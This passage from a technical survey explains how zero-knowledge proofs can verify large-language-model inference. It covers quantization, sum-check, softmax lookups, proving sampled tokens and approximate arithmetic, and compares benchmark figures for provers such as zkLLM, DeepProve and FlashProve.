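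Few comparable measurements exist outside blockchains. *Magnetar brings faster, simpler, quantum-ready zero-knowledge proofs* (Potts, 2026) presents a Microsoft Research system intended to bring proofs for standard programming languages into wider use. Scientific software is harder to prove because the RISC-V version that the Ethereum Foundation proposes for zkVMs has only integer instructions. A program that uses floating-point numbers must imitate each floating-point operation with many integer instructions, all of which the prover must prove. Specialized provers for neural networks usually avoid this extra work by replacing the floating-point numbers with integers.

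## How a neural network is turned into a provable statement

A large language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, usually of a design called the transformer. The model then produces a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the program uses these scores to pick the next token. A forward pass is one run through all the layers. Researchers often test proof systems on the smallest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 124 million weights in 12 layers.

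The usual statement to prove has four parts: a public architecture, a commitment to secret weights, an input and an output.

### Committing to the weights

The provider publishes the commitment to the weights once, and every later proof refers to it. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) commits to the multilinear extension of each weight matrix with Hyrax, which needs no trusted setup.

A commitment fixes the weights but doesn't show that they belong to the advertised model, so somebody has to check that separately. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives part of this job to a trusted registrar, who checks the declared architecture and the size of the numbers, commits to the weights and publishes an identifier for the model.

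### From real numbers to integers

*zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) represents a real number x by an integer q such that x = S(q − z). The scale S and the shift z are typically the same for a whole matrix or layer. With S = 0.01 and z = 0, 0.37 becomes 37 and −1.2 becomes −120.

Multiplying these integers gives −4,440 in units of 0.0001. To get back to units of 0.01, the system divides by 100 and rounds to −44. Without this step, the numbers would grow with every layer until they no longer fit in the field.

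Rounding has no simple polynomial form, so the prover supplies the rounded result as "advice" and proves only that it is correct. In this example, the prover shows that −4,440 − 100 × (−44) = −40, which lies between −50 and 49. If the prover had claimed −45, the difference would be 60, which is outside the range. A lookup argument can check that a number is in the range. Some ranges contain more than four billion numbers, so zkGPT uses a lookup argument called Lasso, which splits each number into pieces and looks them up in much smaller tables.

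### Inside one transformer layer

A layer of GPT-2 works as follows:

1. Normalization rescales each token's list so that its numbers have a standard average and spread.
2. Three weight matrices turn the lists into queries, keys and values.
3. The product of the queries and keys gives a score for each pair of tokens, which measures how much one token should draw on the other.
4. A function called softmax turns each row of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1.
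5. The model uses these numbers to average the values, multiplies the result by another weight matrix and adds it to the original lists.
6. After a second normalization, the lists pass through a large weight matrix, a non-linear activation function and a matrix that restores their original length.

The prover uses sum-check to prove the matrix products, working backward from the output. Sum-check reduces a claim about a product to claims about its two factors, each at a random point. If a factor is a weight matrix, the prover opens its commitment at that point. If an earlier operation produced the factor, the claim becomes the starting point for proving that operation.

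The standard method takes up to about 4nm field multiplications to prepare an n-by-m matrix for this sum-check. Quantized entries have few possible values, so the prover can compute their products with the challenges in advance. The prover then needs about nm field additions, which Qu and colleagues estimate takes nearly ten times less computation.

Softmax is harder to prove. It replaces each score in a row with its exponential divided by the sum of the row's exponentials. Each result depends on the whole row, so a direct lookup table would need an entry for every possible row. Sun and colleagues use the fact that subtracting the same number from every score doesn't change the result. The prover picks the number that makes the exponentials add up to 1, so no division is needed. For the scores 2, 1 and 0, this number is about 2.41. Subtracting it gives −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41, whose exponentials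 are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

The proof only has to show that the exponentials are correct and that each row adds up to 1, apart from rounding, not how the prover found 2.41. Each exponential now depends on a single number, which the system splits into digits to keep the tables small. For example, e^−1.41 is e^−1 × e^−0.4 × e^−0.01, or about 0.368 × 0.670 × 0.990 = 0.244. Three tables with ten entries each replace one table with a thousand. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes a similar method that splits inputs into pieces of 5 to 12 bits and also covers activation functions and normalization.

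Normalization requires a square root, which zkGPT also treats as advice. To prove that y is the square root of x, rounded down, the prover shows that x − y² is between 0 and 2y. For x = 50 and y = 7, the difference is 1, which is between 0 and 14. Some earlier systems used hundreds or thousands of equations to represent each division or exponential.

The lookup argument in zkLLM compares sums of fractions instead of products. If the computation uses the values Sᵢ, and mⱼ counts how often the table entry Tⱼ occurs among them, then

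Σ 1/(X + Sᵢ) = Σ mⱼ/(X + Tⱼ),

and the verifier tests this at one random X. Sum-check can prove such sums directly, and a graphics card can compute the fractions in parallel.

The many range checks for rounding then become a bottleneck. Qu and colleagues merge neighboring rounding steps where they can, so that one check covers both. They also place the rounded values in the circuit's input, so that the circuit can check each step without waiting for the previous one. This makes the circuit wide and shallow, which suits GKR and keeps many processor cores busy, but the prover has to commit to all of the rounded values.

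### Linking the layers, the input and the output

As in GKR, the chain of sum-check claims runs from the model's output back to its input, so a prover can't change a value between two layers.

*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) proves each layer separately, so the proofs must be linked. The prover commits to the numbers at every boundary between layers, and each proof shows that a layer turns the numbers behind one commitment into the numbers behind the next. The first commitment is to the input, which the prover can keep hidden from an outside auditor. The verifier checks that neighboring proofs use the same commitment and that the last commitment matches the output. Without these checks, a provider could combine a valid proof of layer 5 for one prompt with a valid proof of layer 6 for another.

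Liang and colleagues also attach a fresh identifier to each request, so that nobody can pass off an old proof as the answer to a new query. However, their proof covers less of the model, because it starts after the tokens have become lists of numbers and takes the scaling factors for normalization and attention as given. This avoids the most awkward operations, but a provider could use wrong factors and still produce a valid proof. Liang and colleagues suggest having an independent worker recompute the factors, but their experiments don't include this step.

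### Why the witness is so large

The witness is the set of intermediate values that the prover must compute and account for. It is much larger than the model because every token produces new values in every layer.

GPT-2 accepts texts of up to 1,024 tokens. At that length, each of its 12 layers computes 12 separate sets of attention scores, in which every token has a score for itself and for each earlier token. That makes about 76 million scores in total. A system that splits each score into three digits has to account for the digits, their exponentials, the partial products and the rounding, which comes to around ten values per score. Softmax alone therefore adds more than 700 million values, for a model with 124 million weights. Wang puts a single circuit for GPT-2 at more than a billion constraints, which are the equations that the proof has to cover.

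Many of these equations express operations that a processor performs in one instruction. *Spain* (DeStefano, Golub and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of checking that one number is at least as large as another. For k-bit numbers, the usual encoding without lookup tables takes k extra values and k + 1 equations.

The arithmetic is also poorly suited to the hardware. Graphics cards run neural networks fast largely because they have special circuits for multiplying matrices of 8-bit or 16-bit floating-point numbers. The prover can't use these circuits for most of its work, because once it combines its small integers with a random challenge, the results can be any number in the field. With a 254-bit prime, each number fills four 64-bit words, and multiplying two takes 16 word multiplications plus the reduction modulo the prime.

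### How much to prove at once

zkLLM and zkGPT prove one forward pass. This keeps the statement simple, but a model needs a forward pass for every token it generates, so an answer of 500 tokens would take 500 proofs. zkLLM handles models with up to 13 billion weights, while zkGPT's experiments use GPT-2. Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *DeepProve*, consider neither system complete. They describe zkLLM as focused on particular components such as softmax, and zkGPT as a partial implementation for a single token.

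A circuit for the whole generation loop would require a lot of computation. A model generating text stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. According to Gailly and colleagues, a circuit would either grow with the square of the text's length or have to simulate the computer's memory.

DeepProve certifies the finished text instead. A transformer can process all the tokens of a known text at once, and the scores at each position depend only on the tokens up to that point. One pass over the prompt and the answer therefore gives the scores used to choose each token of the answer. The proof must show that these scores are correct and that each token of the answer follows from them. Each weight matrix then appears in one large product instead of hundreds of small ones. However, the user gets no proof until the answer is complete, and the witness for the whole text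 needs a lot of memory. DeepProve can spread the work over several machines to reduce the memory each one needs.

Proving layers separately, as NanoZK does, divides the peak memory roughly by the number of layers and lets different machines work on different layers at the same time. But the prover needs a commitment at every layer boundary, and the total proof grows with the number of layers. Attention is still a bottleneck within a layer. The largest complete layer that Wang proved represents each token with 128 numbers, compared with 768 in GPT-2, because the next size needed more than 64 gigabytes of memory.

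Separate proofs also let an auditor check only some of the layers. Wang ranks layers by how strongly changes to their weights affect the output. In GPT-2, the top half of this ranking accounts for 65 percent of the total sensitivity, compared with 54 percent for a random half. But a provider who knows which layers the auditor will skip can cheat on those, so the full guarantee requires checking every layer.

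*OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) divides the work more finely, into single operations that each have their own proof. Developers can combine these operations for different architectures, while zkGPT's protocol follows the structure of GPT-2 and would need changes for another architecture.

### Proving the choice of a token

With greedy decoding, the program always picks the token with the highest score. The weights and the input then determine the output, and the proof has to show that no other token scores higher. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so this takes about 50,000 comparisons for each token of the answer. With 32-bit scores, one traditional encoding needs about 1.8 million equations for these comparisons, and the encoding in Spain needs about 150,000. The statement also needs a rule for ties.

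Chatbots usually sample instead, which means they turn the scores into probabilities and pick a token at random, so a token with a probability of 30 percent comes up 30 percent of the time. A proof of the forward pass can show that the probabilities are correct, but almost any token is a possible result, so the provider could pick the one it preferred and claim that it came up by chance.

To rule this out, the statement has to include the random number. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the random number is 0.62. The program picks the second token, because 0.62 lies between the running totals 0.5 and 0.8. The weights, the input and the random number now determine the output. Proving the choice of token requires only the running totals and two comparisons.

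The provider must not be free to choose the random number, because it could then run the model with many different numbers, keep the answer it liked best and attach a valid proof. One solution is for the provider to commit to a secret number before it sees the prompt. The client sends a second number with the prompt, and the program derives all its random choices from a hash of both. The proof then has to cover the hash as well.

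### The served model and the proved model

Both ways of choosing a token are sensitive to tiny numerical differences. If two tokens have almost the same score, a rounding error can change which one the program picks, and every later token may change as a result.

Most providers run their models in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* (Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, 2025) points out that programmers usually can't control the order in which a graphics card adds numbers. The same program can therefore give different results in two runs on the same machine.

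Most proofs avoid this problem by covering an exact integer version of the model. The proof matches the service only if the provider also serves the integer version, which means giving up its usual floating-point software. Otherwise, the proof is about a slightly different model, and the provider may be unable to prove an answer it computed honestly. For example, if the two versions pick the same token 99.9 percent of the time, the chance that they agree on all 500 tokens of an answer is only about 61 percent.

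Quantization is also one of the shortcuts that proofs should expose. *VeriLLM* (2025) lists hidden quantization among the ways providers can save money while lowering quality. A proof about an integer model therefore helps a client only if the client knows how well that version performs.

The measured losses are small. Researchers usually report perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real text. In Wang's comparison, perplexity rose by less than 0.5 percent for zkLLM and by about 0.05 to 0.5 percent for zkGPT. NanoZK's 16-bit tables for the non-linear functions raised perplexity by less than 0.0001 in six combinations of models and texts. The errors also didn't build up much across layers. In a 12-layer test model, the typical error grew from 0.00005 with one approximated layer to 0.00014 with all twelve.

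Gailly and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy for DeepProve. The software's documentation gives a cosine similarity of at least 99.6 percent between the outputs of the 12-bit version of GPT-2 and those of the floating-point original. A similarity of 100 percent would mean that the output vectors point in the same direction.

These results suggest that the integer models are about as good as the originals on average. They don't show how often the two give the same answer to the same prompt, because a model can pick different words without becoming worse at predicting text.

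A proof could instead cover every detail of floating-point arithmetic, including a fixed order of operations. DeStefano and colleagues estimate that this would take about 23 billion equations for a single GPT-2 pass over 32 tokens. They consider more than about 500 million unreasonable for most single machines.

### Equations that hold approximately

Spain reduces the number for the same pass to 42 million by requiring each equation to hold only within a small error. To show that x is at least as large as y, the prover supplies a number t whose square is approximately x − y, which is possible only if x − y is positive, zero, or very slightly negative. For 32-bit numbers, this comparison takes one equation instead of 33.

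The proof still uses exact arithmetic. The verifier picks a random prime only after the prover has committed to its values as fractions, and then moves the calculation into a finite field. The prover shows that the squares of all the errors add up to at most ε², so no error exceeds ε.

An honest prover has to be more precise than this guarantee because many small errors can add up. With 2^26 equations, each error should be about 8,000 times smaller than ε. For neural networks, DeStefano and colleagues compute the values in 128-bit floating point. The low-precision run that produced the user's answer would be far too inaccurate, so the provider would have to rerun the model at higher precision. The guarantee limits only the error of each operation, so the user has to work out how far off the final output might be. Spain requires interaction and doesn't hide the weights.

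Bitan and colleagues instead put the approximation into sum-check itself. The prover claims that a sum is approximately H, and in each round the verifier accepts if the two sides of its check differ by at most a tolerance δ. Both parties can then work with rounded numbers throughout.

This gives the prover a new way to cheat. Suppose the claimed total is too high by 1. The prover can add 1/2 to the correct polynomial, which raises the sum of its values at 0 and 1 by exactly 1, so the check passes. At the verifier's challenge, the polynomial is too high by only 1/2. The prover can halve the error this way in every round, leaving about a billionth after 30 rounds, whatever the challenges were. This doesn't work in a finite field, where 1/2 is another nonzero number and no error is smaller than any other.

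The verifier's tolerance therefore has to be much smaller than the error it wants to catch. The analysis relies on the fact that a polynomial of low degree that is large somewhere can be close to zero at only a small share of points. For v variables, degree d in each and a set of |S| possible challenges, the chance that the verifier accepts a total with an error of Δ is at most about

vd/|S| + 2^v · ((v + 1)δ/Δ)^(1/c),

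where c is about 2d if the protocol uses complex numbers. The first term is the bound for ordinary sum-check when all challenges come from S, and the second covers the gradual shrinking.

For the inner product of two lists of a billion numbers each, a soundness error of one half requires the verifier's checks to be 111 bits more precise than the result they guarantee, and an error of 2^−30 requires 227 bits. Bitan and colleagues note that two additional 64-bit words are enough for the 111 bits, but ordinary 64-bit floating-point numbers have only 53 bits of precision, so the prover would need slower software arithmetic.

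Removing the interaction weakens security further. With the Fiat–Shamir transformation, a cheating prover can retry each round until it gets a challenge that shrinks the error unusually fast. For a protocol with r rounds and a soundness error of s, each attempt at a round succeeds with probability roughly s^(2/r). With 30 rounds and s = 2^−30, this probability is about one in four, so 227 bits give almost no security in a non-interactive proof. Bitan and colleagues also describe a cheating strategy that comes close to this limit. They leave open how to extend the method to GKR and how to build polynomial commitments that stay sound when the numbers are only approximate.

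### GKR with rounded numbers

*Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* has since solved the first of these problems. Its protocol handles floating-point arithmetic in circuits that add and multiply complex numbers. The guarantee is about the exact output C(x), although neither party computes it. The verifier always accepts an honest prover whose claimed output is within Δ₀ of C(x), and rejects any output that is off by more than a larger bound Δ, except with a small probability. There is no guarantee for errors between the two bounds.

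The analysis works only on the unit circle, the set of complex numbers at distance 1 from zero. Suppose the verifier picks one of N evenly spaced points on this circle at random. The probability that a polynomial of degree D has an absolute value at that point below α times its maximum on the circle is at most D(α^(1/D) + 1/N). For D = 2 and α = one millionth, this bound is about 0.2 percent when N is large.

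The original GKR protocol merges two claims with a line, and most points on that line don't have coordinates on the unit circle. The new protocol therefore labels the gates with points on the circle instead of zeros and ones. It merges two claims a and b into a + λb, where λ is a random point on the circle. The prover has to choose a and b before it learns λ, so any errors in a and b are unlikely to cancel.

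The tolerances are set in reverse order, starting from the protocol's last check. That check, on the circuit's input, can detect only errors above a certain size. This limit determines how large an error must be one step earlier to remain detectable, and so on back to the output. The number of bits needed grows roughly in proportion to the circuit's depth.

Deep circuits require very high numerical precision. With 100 layers of a million gates each, the protocol has about 6,000 rounds of sum-check. At a soundness error of one half, the analysis has to allow for the error shrinking by a factor of about 2^33 in each round. Every number in the proof would need around 200,000 bits, or 25 kilobytes. The paper shows only that this much precision is enough, so a tighter analysis might reduce it.

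Once the prover has sufficiently accurate gate values, it needs on the order of S log S operations for a circuit with S gates, but each operation would be on numbers of this length. The circuits contain only additions and multiplications, so a transformer would still need polynomial approximations for softmax and its other non-linear functions.

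## Benchmarks: proving neural-network inference

Prover overhead is the resources needed to produce a proof divided by those needed to run the same computation without one. Published figures for neural networks range from 24 to more than 10,000, partly because some provers are much faster than others and partly because researchers differ in what they count in the numerator and denominator.

### What an overhead figure compares

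In *The Cost of Intelligence* (2023), Cao, Cosby and colleagues timed six proof systems on multi-layer perceptrons, simple networks that alternate matrix products with activation functions. One small network took about 0.008 seconds to run and 0.6 seconds to prove with a sum-check method, an overhead of 75 times. The paper's cost equations give the same ratio, although the times they produce are off by a factor of ten. Just after reporting the timings, the paper describes the overhead as "on the order of a 1000x compute blowup". *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, noze's analysis of published proving times, points out that the timings don't support this figure.

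For language models, a prover's overhead ratio also depends on which part of inference it is compared with. A model first processes the whole prompt in one pass, called prefill, and then generates the reply one token at a time. Generating a token usually takes much more graphics-card time than processing a prompt token, because each new token needs its own pass and the card has to fetch the weights from memory again every time. A prover that works from the finished text needs only one pass, so its overhead is higher relative to prefill alone than to the total time taken to produce the reply.

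A prover's speed in tokens per second also depends on whether prompt tokens are counted. If a prover needs 100 seconds for a 900-token prompt and a 100-token reply, its speed is 10 tokens per second with the prompt included and 1 token per second without it.

Batching speeds up both proving and ordinary inference, so comparing a batched prover with a server that handles one request at a time understates the overhead of proving. If the ordinary run uses 8-bit floating-point numbers while the proof covers an integer version of the model, the benchmark compares two different computations.

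### Measurements of six provers

Most published timings come from the people who built the prover. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) ran six provers whose code is public and measured where the time went. Wang co-developed one of them, VeriLoRA, and other groups developed the other five. The three ran the tests on Nvidia A100 graphics cards with 40 or 80 gigabytes of memory, and on CPUs for the provers that don't support graphics cards. They usually took the median of three measurements per configuration after a warm-up run, but measured some of the longest runs only once. Where they could, they also timed the same model on the same machine in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, using 16-bit floating-point numbers.

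| Prover | What it proved | Where most of the time went |
| --- | --- | --- |
| zkLLM | one layer of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights | computing the witness (32–44%), opening commitments (26–36%) |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 with 270 million weights | sum-checks and lookups for rounding and activation functions (45–63% on a graphics card) |
| VeriLoRA | one fine-tuning step, 7 or 13 billion weights | opening commitments (47% for short inputs, 26% for long ones, with 7 billion weights), lookups (27–39%) |
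| VeriDP | one step of privacy-preserving training on very small networks | almost nothing on the witness or commitments |
| Expander | one transformer block | sum-checks (80–85%) |
| ZKTorch | one block of matrix products and activations | committing (56%) |

Fine-tuning here means low-rank adaptation, which leaves the model's weights fixed and trains a few small additional matrices.

Xia and colleagues report that one layer under zkLLM took 341 times as long as the plain run for 1,024 tokens and 249 times as long for 2,048. For VeriLoRA with the 7-billion-weight model, the overhead rose from 5,000 times for 64 tokens to 11,100 times for 2,048.

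These two sets of ratios seem to use different kinds of baseline. The longer zkLLM proof took 47.8 seconds, so an overhead of 249 implies a plain run of 0.19 seconds. A pass over 2,048 tokens through all 32 layers takes about 14 trillion multiplications. An A100 running at half its rated speed would need about 0.18 seconds for all the layers, but only about 6 milliseconds for one. The plain run therefore probably covered the whole model, while the proof covered one layer. If so, the overhead for the same computation is 32 times higher, or about 8,000 to 11,000.

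The VeriLoRA figures, by contrast, probably overstate the overhead. They imply that a fine-tuning step without a proof takes 0.023 seconds for 2,048 tokens, about an eighth of the time that the zkLLM figures imply for a forward pass. A fine-tuning step includes a forward pass, so the run without a proof probably covered only part of the model. VeriLoRA puts the overhead at a factor of about 1,000.

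The absolute times are more reliable. At 47.8 seconds per layer, zkLLM would need about 25 minutes for all 32 layers, whereas its developers reported 803 seconds (about 13 minutes) for a larger model with 13 billion weights. Xia and colleagues used a slower version of the card and a rewrite of the public code, which is interactive and doesn't tie the proof to the weight values. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether the original figure was right.

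DeepProve's developers reported 64 tokens per minute for Gemma 3 on a 24-core server with 512 input tokens. Xia and colleagues got 57 with 24 threads on their own machine. However, DeepProve's timer starts only after the program has run the quantized model and recorded the intermediate values. In Xia and colleagues' test, that preparation took two thirds of the total time of 1,615 seconds. Including it lowers the rate to 19 tokens per minute.

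### Why proving is slow, and what helps

No single step dominates in all six provers. A faster way to commit to data would help ZKTorch a lot but hardly affect Expander, where committing and opening together take at most 5.5 percent of the time.

As the input gets longer, intermediate values also take up a larger share of the time relative to the weights. In VeriLoRA, opening the commitments to the fixed weights of the 7-billion-weight model takes about 11.5 seconds for any input between 64 and 2,048 tokens. Opening the commitments to intermediate values takes 6.2 seconds for the shortest input and 54.6 seconds for the longest. Longer inputs therefore spread the time for the weights over more tokens. In zkLLM, doubling the input from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens raised the proving time by only 42 percent.

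The choice of commitment also affects the client. Expander took 13.5 to 14.2 seconds to prove the same transformer block with an elliptic-curve commitment and 9.3 seconds with a hash-based one. The hash-based proof was about seven times larger, at 6.6 megabytes, but took 2.4 seconds to verify instead of about 6. The two commitments ran over different finite fields, which may explain part of the difference.

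A proof can be impossible to produce if the hardware has too little memory. VeriLoRA's step for the 13-billion-weight model needed at least 45 gigabytes for 2,048 tokens. That was too much for the smaller card, but the larger card finished in 327 seconds. DeepProve needed 260 gigabytes of ordinary memory to prove 1,024 tokens of Gemma 3, a model with 270 million weights, small enough to fit on a phone. DeepProve failed on a 7-billion-weight model in every configuration Xia and colleagues tried. Moving data between devices was a smaller problem, taking at most 8 percent of proving time where they could measure it.

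They also tried to speed up zkLLM by improving its code without changing the protocol. Starting from 29.1 seconds for one layer and 1,024 tokens, they made four changes:

- Keeping the prover running between stages, so that it didn't have to restart, saved 2.3 seconds.
- A standard method for adding up many curve points faster cost 1.3 seconds, because some of the sums were too small to benefit.
- Keeping the witness as integers on the card cost 2.2 seconds.
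- Keeping intermediate values on the card instead of writing them to disk saved 1.3 seconds.

The final time was 29.0 seconds. On the other server, switching to integers had saved 4.8 seconds, possibly because several jobs were competing for the disk there. These timings suggest that results from one machine may not carry over to another. Xia and colleagues don't take them as a limit on what better software can achieve.

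Of the 20 specialized hardware designs reviewed, only three come with results for a neural network, and all three used image-recognition networks. One design made sum-check almost eight times faster, but the complete proof became only 1.3 to 1.6 times faster because the commitment then took most of the time. A more promising approach, TensorZKP, splits field elements into small pieces so that the matrix-multiplication circuits of graphics cards can process them. Its reported speedup over a conventional graphics-card prover is 36-fold, but the test did not use an AI model.

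### How FlashProve works

The fastest prover with public code is FlashProve, which Anthropic introduced on November 2 in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). Its researchers developed it with colleagues from several institutions, including EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion weights. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic describes the work as "intermediate progress".

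The provider first encodes the weights and commits to them. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that this takes about 39 minutes and that one commitment can be used for roughly 16 million requests, or about 0.15 milliseconds of preparation per request. The client downloads about 6.5 megabytes once.

For each request, the prover runs an integer version of the model on the text and records the intermediate values. It then produces a hash-based zero-knowledge proof that these values follow from the committed weights. The test used publicly available 4-bit weights and aimed for 128 bits of security.

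Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, attributes the speed to three design choices. One uses the structure of Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model, in which some layers contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts. *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (孙, 2026), a Chinese article based partly on the technical report, explains that in each of these layers, a small router picks one of 128 experts for each token, and one shared expert processes every token. Only about 17 billion weights are therefore active for any given token.

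FlashProve records and proves only the calculations of the experts that ran, which reduces the multiplications to about 1/24 of what a model using all 400 billion weights would need. The proof must also show that the router picked the right expert, because otherwise the provider could send tokens to any expert. The proof hides which experts ran, since that information could reveal something about the weights.

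Like DeepProve, FlashProve proves the whole text in one pass after the reply is finished. It can prove up to 64 requests together. The requests in a batch share the queries that check the commitment to the weights, and the graphics card can work on several proofs at once.

FlashProve's third choice is to keep the weights in the computer's ordinary memory and send them to the card a few layers at a time, because they take up about 232 gigabytes and the card has only 80. It divides the record of intermediate values in the same way. A single H100, Nvidia's successor to the A100, is enough if the machine has about 290 gigabytes of ordinary memory.

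Batching greatly reduces the time per request. According to 孙's article, one request takes about 58 seconds alone, while 24 requests together take about 223 seconds, or 9.3 seconds each. These times fit a fixed time of about 51 seconds per batch plus 7 seconds per request. For a batch of 64, this formula predicts 510 seconds, close to the 531 seconds implied by the speed Razzaq gives for that size. Larger batches would therefore bring little further gain, and a batch of 64 is already unreliable on an 80-gigabyte card.

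### What one FlashProve proof covers

The headline speed of about 110 tokens per second comes from dividing 24 windows of 1,024 tokens by 223 seconds, so it counts every token in the window, including the prompt. In the main test, however, each proof checked only that the first token after the prompt had the highest score under the committed model, so the system checked 24 output tokens in 223 seconds.

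孙 reports that the researchers tested proofs that check every token of a reply and found no measurable increase in proving time. This makes sense because a single pass already produces all the scores, and comparing them adds little work. If every token needed its own proof, a 500-token reply would take 500 proofs, or about 77 minutes on an H100.

This second test ran at 39.1 checked reply tokens per second, which implies about 360 reply tokens in each window. One proof can therefore cover a complete reply as long as the prompt and reply together have at most 1,024 tokens. For a 500-token prompt and a 500-token reply, each proof takes about 9 seconds of H100 time in a batch of 24, or 0.8 cents at an assumed rental price of $3 per hour. Without batching, the same proof would cost about 5 cents.

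| What counts | H100 time per token, batches of 24 |
| --- | --- |
| every token in the window | 0.009 s |
| reply tokens, if the proof checks all of them | 0.026 s |
| reply tokens, if the proof checks only one | 9.3 s |

A text longer than 1,024 tokens doesn't fit into one proof. Splitting it into separate windows isn't enough, because each token can depend on all the earlier ones. The tests covered only the highest-scoring token, so their timings don't include proving random sampling.

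Anthropic puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times the graphics-card time of ordinary inference. According to Pogorelec, the baseline was an 8-bit floating-point version of Maverick running on eight H100s with vLLM, a common program for serving language models. The overhead per card was about 72 times in general and about 94 times at the highest load tested. 孙 says the baseline run covered only prefill.

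The overhead of 72 would be lower if the baseline included generating the reply as well as prefill. But that figure is for batched proofs, and a single request would have an overhead of about 450 against the same baseline. The overhead would also be higher for a provider whose server is more efficient than the one tested. The comparison is also between two slightly different models, because the server used floating-point numbers and the proof covered integers.

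The client needs about 17 seconds to check an 18.78-megabyte proof on 24 processor threads and 21 seconds on one, so most of the work must be sequential. Running the model on 1,024 tokens takes about 17 trillion multiplications. A processor core that did 50 billion per second would need almost six minutes, so a client with one core saves time by checking the proof. A client with 24 such cores might recompute the result in about 15 seconds. For that client, the advantage of the proof is that checking it requires neither the weights nor the memory to store them.

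The provider also sends the reply before proving it on separate hardware, so a client could act on a manipulated answer several minutes before the check fails.

### The gain over the earlier Maverick proof

Constantin reports that there was only one earlier proof for Maverick, which took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. The open-source system VerInf produced it on a DGX Spark, Nvidia's small desktop computer for AI. 孙 reports that the proof took up 93.6 gigabytes and that checking it took about 17.7 hours on 20 processor cores, which is longer than it took to produce.

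VerInf takes about 51 seconds to prove each token. FlashProve takes 0.009 seconds per token in batches of 24, about 5,700 times faster, and 0.057 seconds per token for a single request, about 900 times faster. FlashProve's proof is also about 5,000 times smaller than VerInf's and about 3,700 times faster to check.

Part of the gain comes from the hardware. An H100 has about 12 times the memory bandwidth of a DGX Spark and probably computes faster by a similar factor. If hardware accounts for a factor of about ten, the software is still about 90 times faster for a single request and 570 times faster with batching. The two systems also set up the proof differently, so these figures are rough, but no plausible correction for hardware would remove most of the gain.

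### Attestable's figures

Attestable, a startup, announced $20 million in funding in August 2026 and wrote that it had solved practical zero-knowledge proofs. It tested Gemma 4 31B, a Google model with 31 billion weights. The company reports 53 tokens per second on one H100 for a single text of 16,000 tokens, and 77 for four texts of 4,000 tokens each. The proofs are 4.35 to 7.92 MiB, and checking one takes 0.16 to 0.65 seconds.

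As of August 12, noze had found no code or other material that would let outsiders repeat the test. Attestable hadn't named its proof system or published a security analysis, so nobody outside the company could check its claim of 100 bits of security. It also hadn't said how much memory the prover needs. The company calls the figures alpha results. Its prover converts all matrix multiplications to integers but, by the company's account, proves the other operations in floating point.

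The speed is plausible given FlashProve's results. All 31 billion of the model's weights are active for every token, so 53 tokens per second means about 1.6 trillion weight multiplications per second. FlashProve reaches about 1.9 trillion, with 17 billion active weights and 110 tokens per second. A batch of 24 FlashProve windows contains about 25,000 tokens, so the two provers also process similar amounts of text at once. The much faster verification is harder to assess without knowing the protocol.

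### The systems side by side

The table gives the figures that developers reported for their own systems, except for DeepProve's proof sizes, which Xia and colleagues measured. Xia and colleagues also inferred zkGPT's input length of 32 tokens from the size of the matrices. The table includes zkAgent, which, like DeepProve, proves a whole generated text. One column gives the time per token divided by the number of active weights, to allow a rough comparison between models.

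| System | Model and active weights | Hardware | Time per token | Time per token and billion active weights | Proof size | Verification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 1 A100 | 0.39 s | 30 ms | under 200 kB | – |
| zkGPT | GPT-2, 0.12 billion | processor only | 0.68 s | 5,500 ms | – | – |
| zkAgent | GPT-2, 0.12 billion | processor only | 0.30 s | 2,400 ms | – | – |
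| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 0.27 billion | processor only | 0.70 s | 2,600 ms | 13–18 MB | 1–3.7 s |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick, 17 billion | 1 DGX Spark | 51 s | 3,000 ms | 93.6 GB | 17.7 h |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 1 H100 | 0.019 s | 0.6 ms | 4.4–7.9 MiB | 0.16–0.65 s |
| FlashProve, one request | Llama 4 Maverick, 17 billion | 1 H100 | 0.057 s | 3.3 ms | 18.78 MB | 17 s |
| FlashProve, batch of 24 | Llama 4 Maverick, 17 billion | 1 H100 | 0.009 s | 0.5 ms | 18.78 MB | 17 s |

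The times for zkLLM, VerInf and FlashProve are based on all tokens processed, while zkAgent's is based only on generated tokens. Gailly and colleagues report up to 1,855 tokens per minute, or about 0.03 seconds per token, when DeepProve runs on several machines, but total computation doesn't fall accordingly.

Other published figures are even harder to compare. noze cites a preprint's figure of 150 seconds per token for Llama 3 with 8 billion weights on a single processor core, but doesn't describe the experiment. At that rate, a 1,000-token answer would take more than 41 hours. NanoZK, which proves each layer separately, needs 0.9 seconds for attention when each token is represented by 16 numbers and 184 seconds when it is represented by 256. Its figure of 68 seconds for a full-size GPT-2 layer is a projection for a graphics card.

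### What the trend supports

Proving inference for large models has become much faster since 2024. Per active weight, FlashProve with batching is about 57 times faster than zkLLM. Moving from an A100 to an H100 accounts for roughly a factor of two, batching for about six, and the proof system and its implementation for the remaining four or five. The real improvement is probably larger, because FlashProve also has to handle the commitment to 400 billion weights and zkLLM covered only some components of a model.

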